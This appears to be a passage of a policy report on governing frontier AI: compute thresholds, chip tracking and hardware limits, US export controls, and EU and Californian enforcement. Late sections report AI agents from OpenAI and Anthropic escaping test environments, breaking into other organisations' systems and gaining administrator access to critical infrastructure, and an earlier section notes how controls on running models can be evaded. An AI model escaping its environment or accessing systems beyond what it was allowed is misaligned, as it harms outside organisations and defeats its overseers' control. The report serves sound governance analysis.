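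A model with the same abilities will need less compute to train every year. This is a serious problem if the threshold is supposed to mark a fixed level of danger, because the threshold would have to fall too. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced developers would have to rise, since they use the savings to train stronger models, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

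Proposals for international agreements differ widely on how much training compute is dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight of them. Only four set compute thresholds, and their thresholds for banning training ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, probably stayed below 10²⁵ because they are small. Developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them to learn from a larger model, and the Commission doesn't require developers to count the compute that trained the larger model. A small model can therefore have abilities that took far more compute to create than is counted in its total.

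Cloud providers can't see such a model either once it can run on a personal computer. Still, dangerous abilities often appear first in the largest models, which the thresholds do cover. That gives officials some time to prepare before smaller models catch up, though it may not be enough.

### Compute used to run models

A model can also become more capable after training if it uses more compute to answer, for example by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or try repeatedly. The numbers are illustrative, but a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would fall below both the EU and California thresholds.

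None of the thresholds Ansari examined counts this compute. The gap is smaller for models above the EU threshold, because their developers must keep assessing and reducing risks for as long as the model is in use. It matters most for models trained with too little compute to reach the threshold, since their developers don't have those duties.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined score, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and running compute. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of another's compute would get the same score if it used a hundred times as much to run. The measure is better in principle but hard to put into law, because the compute behind an answer depends on the task and on how much the user pays, while training compute can be added up once. Legislators would have to choose a typical or maximum amount of running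 compute, as well as the weights.

Cloud providers could extend their customer checks from training models to running them, but this would be much harder. A customer training a model typically makes one large, long booking, while a running model may receive a huge number of small requests, many from other programs. Reading those requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than counting a developer's chip-hours.

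Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models while they run. Fifteen already had a basis in commercial technology, but he judged none adequate against a state that was running the model itself and wanted to evade the controls. Controls built into a model also fail if somebody retrains it to remove them. The measures are more useful with a cooperative provider, which could notice, for instance, that a customer had started running thousands of agents.

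### Developers that own their data centres

Cloud reporting can't detect training by a developer that uses its own computers. xAI trained Grok-3 on its own cluster in Memphis, so the model with the highest compute estimate on Epoch AI's list would not have appeared in any cloud provider's customer records. Google trains its models in its own data centres and is also one of the three main cloud providers, so it would be reporting on itself.

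Governments could instead require anyone with a large cluster to report it. Biden's order did this for clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and very fast internal connections. That is about 101,000 H100s at the speed used above. A cluster of 16,000 H100s would have been exempt, although it could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in five months. Heim and colleagues also noted that the threshold would miss some clusters able to train frontier models.

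Electricity meters offer an outside check, because large training runs draw a lot of power for weeks. Infrared cameras can also detect the heat of an undeclared data centre. But climate simulations and other scientific work can look similar, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Inspectors could use meter readings to decide where to look, and checks built into the chips might eventually show what the chips were computing.

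### Thresholds based on revenue or spending

Some laws and proposals rely less on compute by adding tests based on the company's finances. SB 53 has a revenue test, and Anthropic's June proposals added a test of research spending. Officials would find these figures easier to verify than a developer's estimate of its training compute, because auditors and tax authorities already check company accounts. The figures also don't change when the developer finds a way to train with less compute.

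But a spending test will cover developers with little revenue only if it counts their whole research budget. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, and a test based on that run alone would have missed the company.

Financial tests can also cover companies that pose little risk, since a rich company may train only harmless models. If a law requires a developer to exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, as SB 53 does for its heaviest duties, an efficient developer can still avoid those duties by staying below the compute threshold. If exceeding either threshold is enough, the law covers more low-risk companies.

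Testing a model's capabilities would address the danger more directly. Ansari notes that even researchers who defend compute thresholds want capability tests alongside them. The EU can already act on such tests by designating a model that used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. California has no equivalent power, so SB 53 does not cover a model below 10²⁶ operations, however capable it is, unless the legislature changes the definition.

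## Checks built into chips and controls on chip sales

Cloud records don't cover developers that own their computers, and most figures for training compute come from the developers themselves. AI chips could supply separate evidence of where they are, what they have computed and whether they have stayed within an agreed limit. So far, only tools for checking location have reached the market. Export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips. They rely mostly on older methods such as licences and inspections, but the United States already applies them on a large scale.

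### Measuring where a chip is

A location check works by timing a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns it. The server checks the signature, to confirm that the reply came from that chip, and measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

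d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance, v is the signal's speed and t is the round-trip time. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so it covers 2,000 km there and back in 10 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, because signals travel faster over radio links than through fibre. This raises the limit to 1,500 km.

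Suppose the server is in Singapore. A 10-millisecond reply means the chip is within 1,000 km, which rules out both the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away, and the Chinese mainland, which is farther. The chip could still be in one of several countries, since Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are also within 1,000 km. Replies to several servers narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

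Busy networks and winding cables delay replies, which makes a chip look farther away than it is. So a slow reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip, and a chip that doesn't reply may be switched off. A fast reply is good evidence only if the key has never left the chip, since another device with a copy could answer instead. Even a perfect location check can't show who is using the chip over the internet.

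Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a software version of the method would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, using several dozen servers.

Nvidia already has a related tool, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. A program on each server collects readings from the chips. According to Nvidia, the chip also signs measurements of its own configuration, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration.

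These signed checks work on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The tool checks location using server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that this figure doesn't measure how well the tool prevents smuggling. Nvidia had not announced a start date for the requirement or explained exactly how it would verify locations. It also had not disclosed a penalty for customers that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia would be policing its own customers and would lose a sale whenever it turned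 one away.

### Comparing a training run with its records

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep records that inspectors could compare with a declared training run. As Ansari describes the scheme, software on the chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if the weights change. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server the inspectors trust.

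The developer would give the inspectors its record of the run, including the snapshots and the order in which it used the training data. The inspectors would choose chips at random, read their hashes and look for matching snapshots in that record. They could also repeat a short stretch of training from one snapshot and check whether the result is close to the next snapshot. An exact match is unlikely because small rounding differences between machines add up.

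Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer used 1 per cent of its chips for an undeclared run, an inspector who sampled 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the chips used. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so the scheme needs a register that tracks each chip from the factory. Ansari considers this feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced chips in 2023.

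Inspectors would also need access to weights and training data, which developers guard closely. In theory, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the record is correct without revealing its contents, but such proofs take too much computation for a large training run. Shavit suggested that both sides run the checks on a neutral group of computers that both trust. Existing methods also cannot mathematically guarantee that a forged record would fail the checks.

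Developers can prove narrower claims with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can sign a statement about the code running inside it. For example, a developer could show that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result without handing over the model. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that this protection did not yet work across several AI chips at once. Intel lists multi-chip checks for Nvidia's H100 and B200, so this limitation may be easing, but confirming that several chips are genuine is much easier than verifying a training run on thousands of them.

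### Limits that the hardware enforces

James Petrie and colleagues have proposed hardware that could stop a forbidden training run as well as record it. In their design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case and monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip. This second processor holds a set of rules and a licence that expires after a fixed time.

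The processor counts the chip's operations and compares them with the rules. If the licence expires or the run reaches its limit, it can halt the work. It can also give inspectors a record of how much compute a run used. If someone breaks into the case, the processor erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

Users would have to trust the case, the processor's code and whoever issues the licences. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for security components so that outsiders can examine them. They also suggest that a licence could require approval from all or a majority of an agreed group of governments. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

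Petrie has also designed a version without the separate case. Thousands of small locks spread across the chip would each shut down part of it unless they received fresh permission. Each lock needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects the locks would need to be larger to protect against physical attacks.

The cheapest option is to use the operation counters already in H100s. Nvidia built them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. They might be good enough for a regulator dealing with a cooperative domestic company, but not for a treaty between rival countries.

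### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". None of the mechanisms that rely on evidence from the chip itself was rated "currently deployable".

| Mechanism | What an inspector learns | What the result depends on | Rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip's maximum distance from a server | The chip's key and the server's position | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires research |
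| Trusted execution environment | That stated code ran | The chip maker's keys and the protected area | Requires research |
| Training records | Whether sampled chips did the declared work | The recording software and a complete list of chips | Requires research |
| Operation counter | How much the chip has computed | A counter that the owner can't alter | Requires research |
| Enforced limits | Whether a run stayed within its licence | The sealed case and the licence issuer | Requires research |
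| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | That every party signed | Each party's keys, and rules for a party that doesn't respond | Speculative |

The ratings are one author's reading of published work. Ansari based each one on the most advanced publicly described version and chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed. He did not survey experts, and he took the costs and transistor counts from the proposals without verifying them. Secret government or company projects may be further ahead. The rating for software location checks may already be out of date, because Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available the month after the paper appeared.

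Better designs would also take years to reach data centres. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop controls on the chip, followed by four years for enough customers to install the new chips. If chip makers started in December 2026, the hardware would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects the few companies that now dominate chip manufacturing to lose that position between about 2032 and 2036, after which it would be harder to make everyone adopt such a design.

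### How export controls work

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A seller must find out whether its chip exceeds the performance limits and who will use it. If the rules require a licence, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. After delivery, officials can visit the buyer to check that the chips are still there, and the Justice Department can prosecute people who divert them.

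The government can also permit a sale. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. President Trump said that 25 per cent would go to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, take these figures from licensing records that a House committee chairman released. None of the chips had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

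Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while data centres there served Chinese customers. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts such rentals, and the Remote Access Security Act also targets them. BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited them, which could expose companies that believed they were acting legally to liability.

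Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world, and it also applies when the company using them is based in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres that share work count as one. Sellers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and they can't proceed if the data centre refuses to provide enough information.

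Performance is measured as a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 doing 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. At half their peak speed, 750 H100s would need about ten months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese developer could still rent a useful amount of computing power below the limit, but would struggle to train a frontier model with it in a reasonable time.

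The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States, if the seller reports the transaction. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

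BIS needs staff to check what companies tell it. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reported that the bureau had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. One person can't regularly inspect the data centres of a region that imports so many chips, so BIS depends heavily on records kept by sellers and their customers. Nvidia also visits customers itself after delivery.

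### Smuggling and prosecutions

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people over the alleged illegal transfer of $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China. The figure comes from *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The accused include a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

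An earlier indictment, from November 2025, concerned chips sent through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Deliberately breaking US export law carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. By contrast, Ansari quotes Haydn Belfield as saying in 2025 that diversion is "relatively small and insignificant" by most assessments.

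Seized shipments and court cases reveal only the smuggling that failed, so they can't settle the dispute. But if the middle estimate is about right, the chips that Washington approved for China by May 2026 equal about six years of smuggling at the 2024 rate, so a change in licensing policy could affect China's supply more than better policing.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, raises doubts about how independent enforcement is. Commerce agents had been investigating it for months over suspected smuggling when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues cite. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure. It did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology,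 until 23 November 2026, after Megaspeed's links to Nvidia had become a public scandal.

Congress is also considering Rounds's Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fine when their original information leads to a penalty. The Senate has passed the bill. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. Rewards could be a cheap way to find cases, because an engineer or warehouse worker may know that chips have gone missing long before an inspector arrives.

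### The chip-tracking bill

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location or inventory checks on exported advanced chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026.

According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had agreed by early December to put the measure in the annual defence bill. It had not yet become law, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which restricts sales of chip-making machines.

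Press reports disagree on whether the Chip Security Act requires tracking. The March version of the bill, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would allow either "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled" checks or physical ones, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these and have a year to impose the requirement. Companies might therefore comply without any chip answering a timed message. ZDNet Korea reports that the department could also waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

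Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. A buyer who knows the date can put the inventory in order beforehand. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring visits at short notice in its regulations.

### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Still, Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that no form of tracking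 is feasible.

Chip makers also fear losing exports. Three companies replied in a letter to Congress that reliable checks would lead to faster export approvals and larger sales, but all three develop location technology and would profit from the bill. Honest buyers also bear some of the burden. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed screening now faced a new layer of compliance. He would still accept Nvidia's tool if it helped them get approval.

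The privacy objection depends on what a check collects. A timed message reveals roughly where a chip is, whereas training records could expose a company's data and methods. Nvidia's program falls in between, since its readings show how busy a customer's machines are. Nvidia has published the program's code, so customers can see what it collects, but the readings still go to a service Nvidia runs. Ansari also reports warnings that officials could misuse chip registers and that closer monitoring could infringe civil liberties.

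Foreign governments worry about American control over chips. According to The Decoder, China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its products, and Nvidia denies that there are any. Wccftech reports that Nvidia also says its location service has no kill switch. Other countries can more easily accept a tool that only reports a chip's location than one that can disable the chip. Petrie's designs would make a chip stop working without a valid licence. Governments could share control of the licences, but this is so far only an idea.

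American allies have complaints too. The National reports opposition in the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, to the Match Act, a new American measure on China's access to chips. Lawmakers have softened it so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so. The United States would also negotiate with its allies before imposing the controls on foreign companies.

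### Verification between states

If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of frontier models, neither would accept figures from the other's developers without proof. A shared register could list each country's advanced chips, and location checks and visits could confirm that the chips were in their listed locations. Electricity data could point to undeclared data centres, and training records could show what a sample of the chips had been used for.

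Ansari considers physical inspections possible with today's technology, though they need many people and can't provide continuous monitoring. He finds that several of the tools best suited to a treaty are still at the research stage, including operation counters, training records and enforced limits.

A government would also be a more capable opponent than a company, because it could have specialists take chips apart and alter them. Ansari argues that doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be impractical, and worries more about someone changing the design or sabotaging production at the factory. He thinks it is enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find, even if the hardware isn't tamper-proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the same principle to monitor nuclear material.

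The nuclear comparison has limits. Border guards can detect radioactive material but not chips, and a model's weights are easy to copy. The International Atomic Energy Agency also needs the consent of the states it inspects and can't shut down their reactors remotely. Even so, Mauricio Baker concluded in a 2023 study that, with preparation, countries could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear arms control has been.

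Each side would also have to trust hardware from the other. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe a signed statement from a chip that an American company designed, unless they could examine the design and test samples themselves. American officials would have the same problem with Chinese chips. Shavit's neutral computers would help check records, but not if the chips had recorded incorrect information.

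China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and chips it makes outside an agreement would not have to contain these checks. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's efforts to make its own chips. Chips sold before any redesign would stay in use for years, so an agreement reached soon would have to rely mainly on registers, electricity data and human inspectors.

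## What public authorities can demand, order and punish

Audits, incident reports and chip records can show that a developer has broken a rule, but an authority still has to act on them. The European Commission can make a company give inspectors access to its models and, in serious cases, withdraw a model from the European market. California has to persuade a judge before it can fine a developer or make it change its practices. Congress has not yet passed a general law on frontier models, so federal agencies rely on older powers and on the companies' cooperation.

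### The European Commission's powers

The AI Act gives the Commission four main powers over companies that provide general-purpose models.

| Power | What the Commission can require | When |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance | Whenever it needs them, if the request states its purpose, deadline and the possible fines |
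| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model, including its source code | If the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
| Measures (Article 93) | Steps to comply, safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | If necessary and appropriate; an order for safeguards needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

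The Commission doesn't always have to use the milder powers first. It can fine a company for ignoring a request for information or sending a misleading answer. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum fine in such cases at 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million. But the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* applies the same 3 per cent limit as for other breaches.

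Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult a board of member state representatives before it evaluates a model. It can then test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and alter its internal state while it runs. The Commission's access can match or exceed that of the company's own staff. It can also tell the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. As written, the rules allow far more access than OpenAI has offered Transluce, or even than Anthropic has given METR.

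Finding independent testers may be harder. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contract the expert had with an AI provider in at least the 12 months before the evaluation. This rule would count against some of the most experienced evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, which both work inside developers. It doesn't automatically exclude them, and the Commission can also draw on its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

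The strongest orders, set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*, are to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article calls these "requests", but a company can be fined for not complying. A company can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office. If the commitments address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to settlements in EU competition cases and warns that accepting vague commitments would lead other companies to think the office wants to avoid confrontation.

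The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before fining it. The whole process could take years. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, is the closest precedent. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under that law in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. A developer might replace a frontier model several times in that period.

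In urgent cases, such as a risk of imminent serious harm to health, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens a formal case. It needs only prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that would show a breach unless the company can rebut it. For fast-moving dangers, this power may be more useful than the fines.

In its public guidance, the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if these are not enough. Discussions are quicker than a legal case and can fix a problem before it does harm, but outsiders can't see what the companies agreed to or what the office let pass.

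### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it requested information from AI companies. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August. The legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests by 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, wrote that weekend. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes the post.

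The requests covered safety and copyright. The safety questions went to selected developers of the most advanced models, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission asked how these companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq, these companies had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

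The Commission did not name any recipient. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the requests went to leading developers, but that some providers had not received one because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was on the list. The companies whose agents had just broken into other organisations' systems may therefore not have had to answer formal questions. They may have answered the same questions informally, but a misleading informal answer might not expose them to a fine.

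Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a false answer. Only a request made by formal decision compels a reply. According to Mondaq, the same distinction applies when the AI Office investigates AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models.

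The Act makes no such distinction for the models themselves. The European Commission's *Article 91* provides for only one kind of request and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes Regnier as also calling the August letters "semplici richieste di informazioni" ("simple requests for information"), but in Italian this can just mean that they were requests and not accusations. Under the text of the Act, the recipients therefore had to reply despite the letters' title. A company that refused could still argue that the title misled it, and no court has ruled on the point.

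According to the news site Arab48, the Commission was reviewing the replies in October, including some from Chinese companies. As of early December 2026, no fine or formal finding against a model provider had become public. The requests don't imply that the companies broke any rule. A first round of this size gives the office a picture of normal practice to compare later cases with.

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 also have more time and need not comply until August 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Few of the most capable models will benefit, because developers replace their models so quickly.

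### Whether EU powers cover unreleased models

It is unclear whether companies must report attacks by unreleased models, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and so it is also unclear whether the Commission can investigate those models. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Companies must also notify the Commission about the most advanced models during development, which would make little sense if the Commission had no power over them before release.

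According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model that a company uses itself also counts as being on the market if the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt if they aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights, but this exception doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A frontier developer therefore can't avoid the Act just by keeping its best model for its own staff.

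But the Act's exclusion for research and testing could still protect OpenAI, and the Act defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for use in the EU. A model that runs only in an experiment in an American laboratory seems to fall outside both parts of the Commission's argument. The new procedural rules allow interim orders to keep a model off the market, which makes sense only if the Commission can act before a release. But these rules only fill in the details of the Act and cannot extend it.

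Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have accepted that the Act applied, or it may have given notice only as a precaution.

The Commission can avoid part of the dispute by asking about models that are clearly on the market. OpenAI sells several in Europe, and asking how it tests and secures them would cover many of the same computers and procedures, though it would not let inspectors examine the research model itself.

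### Penalties under the state laws

The three American state laws rely on fines. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. New York and Illinois set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only California could have fined anyone in 2026, because the other two laws take effect in January 2027.

These fines apply to large developers that withhold required documents, make false statements, fail to report an incident or, in California, break their own safety frameworks. SB 53 does not say how to count violations. If a company ignores its framework for 30 days while training a model, a court could count that as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million, or as 30, with a maximum of $30 million.

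SB 53's penalty clause also gives the Attorney General no power to stop a dangerous model or make a company improve its tests. He has had to use older laws for that.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His office had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed the company on 29 September, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the office says OpenAI has still not answered its detailed questions about other incidents.

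The state makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California says that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

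The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. California argues that unsafe testing puts businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that this risk outweighs any value the testing has. It calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment they could escape.

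Bonta said in a statement that the attack was one of "80 known incidents". That number comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents, and nobody has confirmed that every case was an attack on outsiders.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants a court to order OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments. The state also seeks civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of money obtained through unfair practices, and the surrender of profits from those practices (disgorgement). The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC.

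The older laws suit the state's purpose better than SB 53. SB 53 sets no standard for how securely a developer must test, and it is doubtful whether it required the attack to be reported. The Unfair Competition Law lets a judge order changes, and the lawsuit lets California demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The state could in principle still use SB 53 in the lawsuit, since breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

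According to CBS News, Bonta's claim about misleading statements alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. If a court agrees that this was false and misled people, a company could be liable for a safety promise that no law required it to make. Other developers might respond by keeping their promises more carefully or making fewer of them.

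The nuisance claim is harder to predict. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, and they later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioid painkillers, declining to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. California's case against OpenAI concerns the company's own tests rather than what customers did with a product, which makes it more like a case about a polluted river. The state still has to show that the danger reached the public at large, although the known break-ins affected particular organisations.

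OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI". It pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California had not announced a similar lawsuit against Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems. That could matter if the court compares OpenAI's precautions with normal industry practice, but it doesn't make OpenAI's tests safe. As of early December, no court had ruled on either claim.

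### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies, enforces a similar law against unfair or deceptive practices. It usually can't fine a company for its first offence. Instead it obtains an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach.

Such an order can apply to the technology itself. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company that had deceived users about face recognition, delete the algorithms it had developed with their pictures. Having to delete a frontier model would cost a developer far more than any fine under the state laws. But the FTC would have to connect the model to the deception. Everalbum's algorithms were connected to it through the users' pictures, whereas a false statement about safety tests would play no part in how a developer built its model.

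### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the fine it expects to pay is larger than what it gains by breaking the rule. The economist Gary Becker developed this reasoning in 1968. In symbols, the condition is:

pF > G

F is the fine, p is the probability that an authority discovers the breach and imposes the fine, and G is the gain.

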